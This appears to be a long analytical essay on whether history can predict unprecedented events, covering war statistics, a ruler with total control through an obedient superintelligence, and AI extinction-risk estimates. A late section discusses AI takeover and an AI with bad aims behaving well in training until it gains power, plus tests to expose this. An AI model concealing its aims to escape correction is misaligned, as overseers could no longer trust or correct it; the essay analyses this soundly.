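All these forecasts assume that whatever produced the past events will keep working the same way. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper, gives an example where it didn't. A forecaster in 1864 who used only the record would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, because none ever had been. Three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901 were killed. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those decades would have expected five more killings in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

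Clauset found a stable pattern in how deadly wars were over 180 years, even though armies went from muskets to missiles and the number of states and the world's population grew enormously. He calls this "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation." One possibility he mentions is that wars among the European powers became less common just as wars elsewhere happened to become more common.

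The stability is some evidence that war deaths depend less on weapons than one would think. If states usually stop fighting when the losses become unbearable, for example, better weapons might only bring them to that point sooner. But stopping takes time, and a large exchange of nuclear missiles could kill hundreds of millions of people in hours. Only one country had nuclear weapons during the only war in which they were used, so the record doesn't show whether unbearable losses would stop such an exchange.

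Cirillo and Taleb's curve has a related problem. Their fitted values imply that about 1 in 900 conflicts above the 145,000 threshold would kill more than 90% of humanity. For most of the past 2,000 years that rate was far too high, since no Roman army could have reached Australia or the Americas. As they point out, people now have the technology to kill everyone. The present chance could be well above or below 1 in 900, because it depends on things that past death tolls don't record, such as how many warheads exist, where they are aimed and who can stop a launch.

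The same difficulty affects other new technologies. titotal notes that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would measure harm from current systems, not from the future ones people worry about.

### Comparing how the causes work

To find out whether the causes are the same in a new case, we have to look at how they produce their effects. The philosopher Daniel Steel described a method for this in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott recently discussed the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, in connection with research on large language models. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on grain and nuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Researchers may not feed it to people to find out whether humans respond more like rats or mice.

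Biologists compared how rats, mice and people process the poison. In all three, liver enzymes first turn it into a compound that damages DNA. Other enzymes can then make the compound harmless before it does much damage. Mice are very good at this, while rats and people are not, so the evidence from rats is the better guide to people.

Steel calls the obvious objection the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that people resemble rats in every way that matters, a researcher would have to know how aflatoxin works in people from beginning to end. But then she would already know whether it causes cancer in people and would not need the rats.

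Steel argues that a researcher doesn't have to compare everything. She need only compare the stages at which rats and people are likely to differ, and can skip those that work alike in all mammals. She can also save effort by looking at late stages. If every earlier difference that matters must affect how much DNA is damaged, she can compare the damage and ignore the steps that led to it. Partial knowledge of people, combined with fuller knowledge of rats, may then be enough to judge whether results in rats apply to people.

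Critics accept that this can work for aflatoxin, because people had been eating mouldy grain for centuries and researchers could look for damage that had already happened. It is much harder to use for predictions. A government that wants to know whether a policy tested in another country will work in its own can't examine the late stages at home, because the policy hasn't started there. It can compare only the early stages and hope that the rest will follow. Economists have proposed statistical methods instead, but these often require so much information about the new country that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone, which makes the reasoning circular again.

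Total control has the same problem as the untested policy. Suppose a past ruler harmed people because he wanted something that would hurt them, his officials agreed to carry it out, and the victims failed to escape or resist. By definition, nobody could use force to block the orders of a ruler with total control or threaten him for giving them, so if he wanted to do harm, he would meet fewer obstacles than any past ruler. But we can't tell from this comparison whether he would want to. That may depend on whether past rulers acted from fear or from desires they would still have if they were safe.

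### Two causes that always came together

It is hard to separate such motives if rulers with more power also faced greater threats. A simple example shows why. Let p be a ruler's power and s the strength of the threats against him, and suppose that p and s were equal in every past case. The harm each ruler did was always 2p. Two models fit this record perfectly:

harm = 2p

harm = 3s − p

In the first model, power (p) causes the harm. In the second, threats (s) cause it and power by itself does good. Both models give a harm of 6 when p and s are both 3, and 12 when both are 6. But for a ruler with great power and no threats, where p is 10 and s is 0, the first model predicts a harm of 20 and the second predicts −10, a benefit.

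Another thousand rulers with equal p and s would not help anyone choose between the two models. Both would predict each ruler correctly, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 every time. Someone might prefer the first model because it is simpler, but that preference belongs in her prior, since the rulers give no evidence for it.

Nor is the problem limited to two models. For any number k, the formula

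harm = (2 − k)p + ks

gives 2p whenever p and s are equal. Setting k to 0 gives the first model and setting it to 3 gives the second. For the powerful ruler without threats, the formula predicts 20 − 10k, which can be any number at all. The past cases are therefore compatible with every possible answer, although each of them fits the formula exactly.

It would not help if some past rulers had a p of 10 and others had an s of 0, because nobody would have seen the two values together. A case can be far outside the record because it combines values in an unusual way, even when no single value is extreme.

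This happens in published research too. *When Can History Be Our Guide* examined studies of how democracy affects countries and of United Nations peacebuilding, and found that many scholars were unknowingly drawing conclusions that came more from their models than from their data.

Cases in which p and s differ can help us find k. Suppose historians find a ruler with p at 5 and s at 4. The first model predicts a harm of 10 and the second a harm of 7, and in general the predicted harm is 10 − k. If the actual harm was 7, then k is 3.

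But nobody can measure harm exactly. With this ruler, an error of 1 in the measured harm changes k by 1, which changes the prediction for the powerful ruler without threats by 10. A ruler with p at 5 and s at 1 would be more useful. The general prediction for him is 10 − 4k, so the same error changes k by only a quarter and the final prediction by 2.5. A few rulers who had great power and little to fear may therefore be better evidence than hundreds whose power and danger rose together.

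Even in these cases, the calculation assumes that the formula still holds when s reaches 0, but behaviour might change suddenly there, as water does when it freezes in Hume's example.

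## What can past rulers tell us about one with total control?

In 2026 two members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, debated how a person with total control would treat everyone else. Seth Herd was cautiously optimistic, while cousin_it, who writes under that pseudonym, expected most people to suffer. They privately exchanged and revised drafts for about ten rounds, and published them after a month, still in disagreement.

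Both assumed that the ruler would get his power from an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine far more capable than any human. But they argued mostly about the ruler himself, and much of what they said would apply to any ruler whom nobody could remove from power.

### The pessimist's case

cousin_it accepts that the situation would be new, but "not 100% new", because some people have had great power over others before. He says that subjects usually fared worse the more absolute and less accountable that power was. His main example is King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the people of the Congo in the same years. Since the ruler was the same man, cousin_it puts the contrast down to how much more power he had over the Congolese.

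Leopold used forced labour to get rubber from the Congo, but a ruler whose machines made everything would have no use for it. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, who still fared terribly. He also imagines a ruler so rich that he can easily spare land for his favourite creatures. Those might not be humans, since the ruler could create new creatures that he liked better.

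Even a ruler who meant well might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. A wise machine could advise him against it, but cousin_it thinks rulers want yes-men and would insist on a machine that flattered them. After years of flattery, a ruler might come to see other people as less important or less real.

### The optimist's case

Herd thinks history is a poor guide because no past ruler's power was secure or absolute. No ruler could prevent his own death, and many monarchs risked torture for themselves and their families if they fell. They also needed their subjects' wealth, and their advisers had reason to lie to them. Herd attributes most of the harm that rulers did to insecurity, greed, ignorance and flattery, and he thinks total control with an honest ASI would remove all of these. Since he believes most people have more goodwill than ill will, he thinks such a ruler would probably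 behave well and become a better person over time.

He puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90–99%. He sees a 1–10% chance that the people most likely to get control of an ASI are cruel enough to produce a truly horrible outcome.

Herd also concedes that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, that some of them would never improve, and that even a decent ruler could make a huge moral mistake and refuse for ever to correct it. In the notes to his longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he adds that leaders tend to collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions and stick to bad decisions, so they may order their ASI to flatter them too. He calls his guesses unreliable and says he found almost no other close analysis of the question.

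Herd thinks putting one person in charge would be less dangerous than giving many people machines that can invent new weapons, because the most vicious of those people might strike first, but he doesn't recommend it. cousin_it answers that everyone else's defences would improve along with the weapons, and that spreading power to the people it affects has usually worked well. His example is India, where he says the huge famines of British rule ended with independence. Both would prefer that nobody built such machines, or that the machines followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

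### If history doesn't apply

Herd names specific differences between total control and past power, and gives reasons why they would affect a ruler's behaviour. He therefore has a proper reason to doubt that past rulers' behaviour is good evidence of how one with total control would act. How much this should change someone's view depends on what they would believe without the history.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a ruler with total control would treat people badly, and the record of past rulers raises it to 80%. Her odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so she has given the record a likelihood ratio of 4. If Herd convinces her that the record is irrelevant, the ratio becomes 1 and her probability returns to 50%. If he convinces her that the ratio should be only 2, her probability falls to 67%.

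A probability of 5%, about the middle of Herd's range, is odds of 1 to 19. Criticizing the historical record can't move her there from even odds, because that would take new evidence that is 19 times as probable if the ruler would be kind as if he would be cruel.

Herd does offer a further reason. He argues from psychology that circumstances largely shape people's conduct and character, and that people behave better when they are safe and happy. He says himself that the support for this is indirect. Suppose his theory, if correct, implies a 97% chance of a good outcome, and that we would otherwise put the chance at 50%. Let p be the probability that the theory is correct. To get an overall chance of 90%, we need

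0.97p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.9

which gives a p of about 0.85. So on these figures Herd has to be at least 85% sure of a theory that nobody has tested on a secure ruler. That is hard to reconcile with calling his guesses unreliable.

cousin_it needs support for his extrapolation as well, since the trend he relies on may have been due to fear. To judge either side, we have to separate the ways in which power might affect conduct. Power may attract bad people, make them afraid of losing it, free them from needing their subjects, cut them off from the truth and remove anyone who could correct them. Total control would make some of these problems better and others worse.

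### Who gets power

Cruel people may be more likely to seek power and to win it. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects that anyone who took over the world would probably have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, a readiness to manipulate people and psychopathy. Herd thinks powerful people have only modestly worse characters than average, partly because people also gain power by being trustworthy and cooperative.

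A trait that is rare in the population can be much more common among rulers if people who have it are more likely to gain control. Suppose 1% of people are sadistic, and a sadist is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control. For every 10 sadists who did, there would be 99 others, so the chance of a sadistic ruler would be 10 in 109, or about 9%. If sadists were only twice as likely to gain control, it would be about 2%. Neither Herd nor Davidson has measured how much more likely sadists are to gain control, and Herd's 1–10% figure depends on it.

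Fear may explain why a decent person did cruel things in office. But some people are already cruel when they seek power, and being secure after the takeover does nothing to change that.

The selection would be weaker for someone who came to power without seeking it. *So you've taken over the world*, a thought experiment addressed to a new world ruler, describes the head of an AI project who cripples his competitors because he fears a disaster, and soon finds that he can control the world. Heirs to a throne are a historical example. They got power by birth, so their conduct is better evidence of what power itself does than the conduct of someone who fought his way to the top.

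### Leopold II and the people a ruler needs

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled two countries at once. Leopold improved living conditions in Belgium but ran a brutal tyranny in the Congo, so his character alone can't explain how he treated people.

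Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory, which he developed with three colleagues, to explain the contrast. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 million francs a year. If he needs the support of 100 people, he can pay each of them 500,000 and keep half the money. If he needs a million people, the whole sum comes to only 100 francs each, so he does better to spend it on roads, schools and security that everyone can use. The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler draws his supporters, matters too. If the next ruler will choose 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a supporter who changes sides has about a 1 in 10 chance of keeping his privileges. With a selectorate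 of 100,000, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so he will stay loyal for less.

Under the constitution he inherited, Leopold needed fairly broad support to rule Belgium, but he needed only a few people's support to rule the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita writes in *Dateline Congo* that rulers who depend on so few people do best by making them "fat and happy", even at everyone else's expense.

Racism could also explain how Leopold ruled the Congo. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who later ruled the same country and was the same race as his subjects. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition and looted the state. This is good evidence that a ruler doesn't need to be racist to plunder the Congo, although racism may still have made Leopold's rule worse.

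The natural experiment is weaker than Bueno de Mesquita suggests, because the ruler was the same but the two countries differed in ways besides how they were governed. Leopold lived among the Belgians, whereas he acquired the Congo to make money. Historians also knew how both reigns had turned out long before anyone proposed selectorate theory. The contrast fits that theory, but it fits cousin_it's and Herd's explanations just as well.

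With total control, the winning coalition shrinks to nobody. The ruler would then have no political reason to provide schools or roads, but he would also lose one reason to neglect the public. In a small-coalition state, a ruler who spends his supporters' share on everyone else may lose his job, and a ruler with total control would not face that risk. The theory therefore no longer predicts how he would treat people, which would depend on what he wanted.

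Bueno de Mesquita discusses what autocrats do with money they can spend as they like. He names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as rulers who used it for the public good. He thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how, and that most autocrats, like Mobutu and Ferdinand Marcos, simply stole. This is an informal list of men who had already won a struggle for power, so we can't use it to estimate how common each type is among people in general. Even so, it is discouraging for Herd, because it covers what rulers chose to do once they had paid to stay in power.

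### Generosity when it costs nothing

Leopold needed the Congolese people's labour but not their support. A ruler with an ASI would need neither, so we have to look at other cases.

| Group | Did the powerful need their support? | Did they need their labour? | Did they want their land? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgians under Leopold II | Yes | Yes | No | Living conditions improved |
| Congolese under Leopold II | No | Yes | Yes | Forced labour and brutal rule |
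| Native Americans in the early United States | No | Mostly no | Yes | Killing and loss of land |
| Household pets | No | No | No | Mostly good |

The treatment of Native Americans shows that powerful people can harm those they have no use for if those people are in the way. Herd answers that settlers wanted Native Americans' land, whereas a ruler with the resources of many planets would gain almost nothing by taking anyone's home. He points out that powerful people usually look after their pets and children. But pet owners also decide which animals to breed and which to put down, and cousin_it fears something close to this.

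Herd's argument about cheap generosity can be made exact. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. Suppose a ruler has resources R, gives x to everyone else, and cares about their satisfaction a times as much as his own. He will choose x to make this as large as possible:

ln(R − x) + a × ln(x)

The best choice is x = aR / (1 + a). If a is 0.01, he gives away about 1% of what he has. If his resources grow a million times larger, so does the gift. So a ruler who cares very little about other people might still make them all rich, as Herd predicts.

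The result holds only if *a* is above zero for the people concerned. If it is zero, they get nothing however rich the ruler becomes, and a ruler who enjoys their suffering can use his wealth to cause more of it. Leopold's example is worrying here too, because he invested "virtually nothing" in improving conditions in the Congo, according to *Dateline Congo*, which suggests his *a* for the Congolese was close to zero. Herd says few people give exactly nothing to strangers, but Leopold could care about one group of subjects and hardly at all about another.

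The formula also measures only wealth. A ruler could give everyone a mansion but forbid them to leave it, practise their religion or criticise him.

A commenter on Herd's essay objected more broadly that a motive of profit or pleasure doesn't excuse powerful people who hurt others, because evil ordinarily means harming others for a small gain. The commenter summed up Herd's position as "the real dictatorship has never been tried." Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler with total control, and that someone with few principles can still have more empathy than sadism.

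The commenter is right that past conduct is evidence about character. A man who would let a thousand people die for a little more money has shown how little he cares about them, and giving him all the money in the world wouldn't make him care more. Herd is also right that the same man may stop killing when he no longer makes money from it. They disagree about how often people would live well under a ruler who is indifferent to them and has nothing to gain from harming them.

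### Fear of losing power

Total control would remove every real threat to the ruler, and Herd relies most on this change. If fear made past rulers cruel, they should have become kinder as they became safer.

Bueno de Mesquita describes the opposite pattern. An autocrat is more likely than a democratic leader to lose office in his first two years or so, and less likely to after that. While he is in danger, he has reason to behave like a democrat. Once he has survived, he is "liberated" to show what he is really like. Bueno de Mesquita bases this on his theory and on how long leaders stay in office, and he does not measure cruelty before and after. Even an established autocrat also has a coalition that could turn on him. But to separate the two causes, we need cases in which a ruler's power grows while his danger shrinks, and these cases favour cousin_it.

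Leopold's rule in the Congo is another such case. He governed it from Europe and never went there, so its people couldn't threaten his life. World opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to give up the colony in 1908, but he remained king of Belgium. Fear for his own safety is therefore a poor explanation of what he did to the Congolese. Greed is a much better one, and Herd lists greed among the causes that total control would remove.

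Slaveholders in the American South had almost unlimited legal power over the people they enslaved, but they also feared revolts and lived off forced labour, so we can't tell from their cruelty which of these mattered most. Herd says the nobles of late imperial Russia were usually selfish towards their serfs but rarely sadistic, and that their worst abuses seem to have come when they faced financial ruin. If that is right, it supports his argument. But he says that all he knows about the period comes from questioning two AI models, so a historian needs to check it. Comparing monarchs who faced a serious risk of being overthrown with monarchs who faced almost none would be more useful than either example.

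A ruler may still be afraid when no one can threaten him, because a suspicious ruler might never believe he is safe. One commenter on the debate noted that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with this worry might try to control everyone's opinions so that they kept admiring him. Herd replied that the worry is far milder than fear of torture, and that the easiest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. He conceded that the ruler could also have his ASI make them admire him.

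### What the ruler knows

Many of the worst disasters under dictators were mistakes. Herd gives the example of a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. He kept the promise by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed in later years, and then he killed himself. Herd estimates that famines from bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as rulers' malice. Mao's Great Leap Forward was one of these disasters, which is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita's view that Mao meant well.

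If Herd's estimate is right, perfect information would have prevented most deaths under past dictators. This is his best-supported claim, because it doesn't require the ruler's character to change. An ASI could have told Mao how his policies were affecting the harvest, and he would have had good reason to listen.

The claim has two weaknesses. Better information helps a ruler get what he wants, so it makes a cruel ruler more effective. The claim also assumes that he wants the truth. Herd expects an ASI to be honest unless someone orders it not to be, and thinks a ruler who gave such an order would remember it and so find it harder to deceive himself. But cousin_it expects rulers to demand flattery from the start.

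*So you've taken over the world* says that human advisers who fear the ruler will tell him what he wants to hear, even if he sincerely asks for criticism. It recommends giving some people enough security that he couldn't destroy them even in anger. This is sensible advice, but a ruler who followed it would no longer have the total control that made his advisers afraid to criticize him.

### When nobody can correct the ruler

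Elections, coups and invasions have removed many bad rulers, and old age removed the rest. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) measures how much difference a single leader makes by comparing a country's economic growth before and after a leader dies in office. It uses deaths because a heart attack or a plane crash comes at a more or less random time. A bad economy can itself cause other changes of leader, which would make the comparison misleading.

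One study covers 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since the Second World War, 105 of whom died in office. It excludes the 28 who were assassinated, because conditions in the country may have prompted the killings. Of the other 77 deaths, which were natural or accidental, 57 had enough data on economic growth.

For each death, let D be average growth in the T years after it minus average growth in the T years before. Growth varies by luck from year to year, and σ is the size of that variation. If leaders make no difference, D² should average 2σ²/T. Dividing the actual average of D² by this figure gives a ratio J, which should be close to 1. If leaders do matter, and successive leaders are no more alike than any two others, then on average

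J = 1 + θ²T/σ²

where θ is the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Suppose T is 5 years and σ is 5 percentage points. Luck alone would make D² average 10. If it actually averaged 14.5, J would be 1.45 and θ would be 1.5 points a year.

Those inputs are only an illustration, but Jones and Olken did find an effect of 1.5 points. They found it in autocracies but found no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was larger where no party or legislature limited the leader.

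Because the method squares D, it detects large changes in either direction. It therefore shows that unconstrained leaders differ more in their effects, but not that they are worse on average. Jones and Olken reported in the abstract of a 2003 draft, *Do Leaders Matter?*, that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies, but they didn't repeat this in the abstract of the 2005 version. Growth is also a poor measure of kindness, because a ruler can raise output with forced labour.

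If the pattern extends to total control, the outcome would depend even more on who the ruler was. *Leader Value Added*, a later study that estimates the contribution of every national leader since 1950, points out that Jones and Olken's result reveals little about any particular leader. This limitation matters because there would be only one ruler, with no later ones to offset the effects of a bad one. The 57 deaths also changed how countries developed, which suggests that mortality has been a check on autocrats, and a ruler whose ASI could stop him from ageing would escape that check.

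Herd replies that such a ruler would have centuries to reflect and would hear a lot of criticism. A commenter answers with a thought experiment about a three-year-old ruler who gets whatever he asks for, never meets a difficulty unless he requests one, and doesn't mature unless he asks to. The commenter doubts that the child would grow into a good person, or even a tolerable one, and sees no reason to be much more confident about an adult. People often improve because something goes wrong in their lives, and a comfortable ruler could distract himself forever.

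The comparison exaggerates, because an adult ruler already has a conscience and some experience of other people. But Herd's argument requires the ruler to keep choosing to improve, not just be free to, and the commenter thinks an early whim could just as easily send him in some stranger direction from which he never returned.

### Experiments on power

Psychologists can give people a small amount of power and watch what they do with it. In experiments that Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. They could choose an option that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers and options each leader had, using 478 participants. Leaders with more followers made more of the selfish choices, as did leaders with more options.

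In a second experiment with 240 participants, the researchers followed leaders over repeated decisions. Leaders who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but having power still made them behave worse over time.

These leaders had complete control over the payments, and their followers could not punish them. The experiment therefore combined, on a tiny scale, power and security, which have rarely occurred together in history, and the leaders with more power still behaved worse. This counts against the idea that power corrupts only through fear. Herd could reply that the leaders had something to gain, since each selfish choice earned them money, and that a laboratory session is a poor substitute for centuries of reflection. Both replies are fair, but neither gives his prediction experimental support.

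DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that the effect of power depends on the person. They asked students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, knowing that it might run out. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while those who cared a great deal took about 5.5.

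This is close to Herd's more careful claim that secure power would bring out whatever is already in a person. That would be reassuring if the ruler were decent, but Davidson expects one who isn't.

But experiments that create a feeling of power through a writing task have a poor record. In a large replication project published in 2016, Ebersole and colleagues repeated an experiment in which writing about having power had made people worse at seeing another person's point of view. They found essentially no effect across about twenty universities. That failure is a reason to put little weight on a difference of one point among students, though it doesn't refute DeCelles and colleagues, who measured something else. Bendahan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving people actual power over real money.

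### If the ruler is a machine

In a note he calls rough, Davidson asks whether a world seized by an AI would be worse than one seized by a human with AI's help. He leans towards thinking the human would be worse, but he isn't confident in his conclusions.

Davidson began by comparing how humans and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and so does ordinary life. Companies train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a child's. He found the systems of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most people, and thought an AI less likely than a human to act from revenge or sadism.

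Seizing power is evidence about the values of whoever does it, so the relevant comparison is between humans and AIs that would seize power. An average human or AI might never do so. Suppose we score values from bad to good, and a human is equally likely to score −2, −1, 1 or 2. We know less about a future AI, so its possible scores are further apart, at −6, −2, 5 or 7. The average is higher for AIs, at 1 compared with 0 for humans. But if only those with a score below zero would seize power, the average among them is lower for AIs, at −4 compared with −1.5 for humans.

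Davidson then questions whether a takeover would stem from bad values. An AI with good aims might seize power to pursue them because its developers had failed to make it obedient and law-abiding. If its readiness to break rules is unrelated to how good its aims are, the takeover is no evidence about those aims, and the averages stay at 0 and 1. He expects something in between, since developers who failed to make an AI obey have probably also done less well at giving it good values.

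A human ruler who seized the world out of ambition has revealed more about his character than one who did it to prevent a catastrophe, although both may claim they were preventing a catastrophe. Davidson agrees with Herd that many bad people do harm because it is useful to them, and so might behave better once their power was secure.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several commenters rejected Davidson's starting point. One thought his conclusion was right if giving AI systems good values is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected it to become harder as developers rely more on rewarding AI systems for completing tasks. Davidson raises a similar worry in the note.

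Another commenter argued that an AI was much more likely than a human to wipe out humanity, since almost no competent person wants to. Someone replied that we have no good evidence for this, because "no human in history has ever achieved that level of power." Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace everyone with machines he preferred might do so.

This reply goes too far if it means that we know nothing. As the first of them answered, we know a good deal about what humans want, and most of what they want, such as love, admiration or obedience, involves other people. But wanting other people around doesn't guarantee treating them decently, since a ruler who wants everyone to cower also needs them alive.

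The most serious objection is that a capable AI that wanted to take over would behave well before it had power, because bad behaviour during training would lead its developers to change it. Good behaviour would then be equally probable from an AI with good aims and one with bad aims, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. An ambitious courtier who is charming until he reaches the throne presents the same problem.

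A defender of Davidson's view suggested testing whether an AI would stop being nice if developers convinced it that it had already taken over. Suppose we think an AI is 50% likely to have good aims. Suppose also that an AI with good aims would behave well in 99% of such tests, while one with bad aims would usually see through them, but would be fooled and behave badly 20% of the time. Passing one test would raise the chance of good aims only to 55%. Passing ten independent tests would raise it to 89%, but the tests are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that can recognise one can probably recognise the others.

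## Can an event unlike any other be given a probability?

Seth Herd put the chance of a good outcome under a ruler with total control at 90–99%, but called his guesses unreliable. Anyone who gives a percentage for an unprecedented event has to explain the basis for it. Much of the argument about such figures concerns human extinction caused by AI, which estimates put at anywhere from almost zero to more than 10%.

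Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of this risk. They object that nobody has justified the figures in use, and that a percentage makes a guess look more scientific than it is. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

### Three ways to justify a figure

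According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by asking for trust.

Induction means estimating a probability from past frequencies, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

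Deduction uses a theory of how the event comes about. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is smashing six busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, and can then calculate that the chance of catching him is exactly two in three. Astronomers can do something similar for large asteroids because the system is purely physical. For AI, some researchers assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain performs, and then estimate that amount. Even if they are right, we couldn't tell from this whether people would control the machine.

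That leaves subjective probability, a number based on the forecaster's own judgement. She asks people to trust the number because of her record, without explaining it.

A wider survey of the field supports part of this complaint. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of catastrophe. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

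Even with a model, people can disagree. Two teams estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker would catch the virus by the chance that it would then escape, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Choosing a reference class

Induction is hard even for ordinary events, because every event belongs to many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 22-year-old with a sports car will crash this year. Of the 50,000 drivers in her city, 2,500 crashed last year, or 5%. Of the 400 who are her age and drive a similar car, 48 crashed, or 12%. Three of those 400 live in her street, and none crashed. As the class narrows, its members become more like her, but there are fewer of them to count. The narrowest class contains only this driver in this year, and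 it has no record. Choosing which class to use is called the reference class problem, and there is no formula for solving it.

A car crash is also unique if it is described in enough detail, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They suggest that the choice of data might change the estimate for car accidents by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left it, but Tetlock points out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, and there are past cases of all three. He thinks comparing an event with broader classes like these is useful even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

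Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was. This is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much less informative the past becomes. One way to find out is to estimate the probability using many different reference classes and see how much the estimates differ.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outdoes people at thinking in general. These are some of his results for the chance of human extinction within fifty years:

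| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly arrived, more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Estimates based on the same kind of precedent can differ as much as estimates based on different kinds. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction for us. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the others have never wiped out a species. The same extinctions therefore give a figure of 6% if the reference class is "arrivals of a great ape species", and 0.1% if it is "arrivals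 of a primate species", since there are about 450 primate species.

No invention that seemed threatening has ever killed everyone, so he used the Jeffreys prior, which gives an estimate of 0.5 / (n + 1), where n is the number of inventions that seemed threatening. The estimate is about 6% with seven inventions and 0.6% with eighty, and he acknowledges that the choice of inventions is subjective.

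The method of averaging matters even more. Across his classes, the ordinary weighted average is about 4%, while the geometric one is about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing to the sum. Their geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff concludes that a reasonable prior for extinction by 2070 lies anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a range of about 1,700-fold. He calls the exercise rough and warns against treating it as final. Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others.

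The range counts against any claim that all past experience makes the danger negligible, or that it makes doom more likely than not, because few of his classes support either. It doesn't set a limit on the risk, since someone else might choose different classes. Most of the high figures come from what humans did to other animals, so a person who expects extinction should be able to say why that comparison is a good one.

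This is a question about causes, and evidence can bear on it. People drove many animals extinct by hunting them and spreading disease, and a machine might do neither. Freitas-Groff answers that these were just ways of using a place without regard for whoever already lived there, and that a machine could do the same by other means. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, and past extinctions give no evidence about those.

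### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past records can't show who is right about very small risks. People might still trust whoever has forecast best in the past when nobody can justify a probability.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million. A forecaster who says 1% will nearly always score 0.0001, and one who gives the true figure will nearly always score almost exactly 0. If both also give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, they each score 0.09 if he wins and 0.49 if he loses. The result of that one election changes their scores by 0.40, which is 4,000 times the usual gap between them on the rare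 event.

Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he reports 1% when the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, each would need to make about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

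This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, the effect of chance on their scores cancels out on the ordinary questions, where their answers are identical. By either score, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question was about an event with a true chance below 1%. The error would be even easier to detect if someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events. If her figure were right, she should expect three of them to happen, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%.

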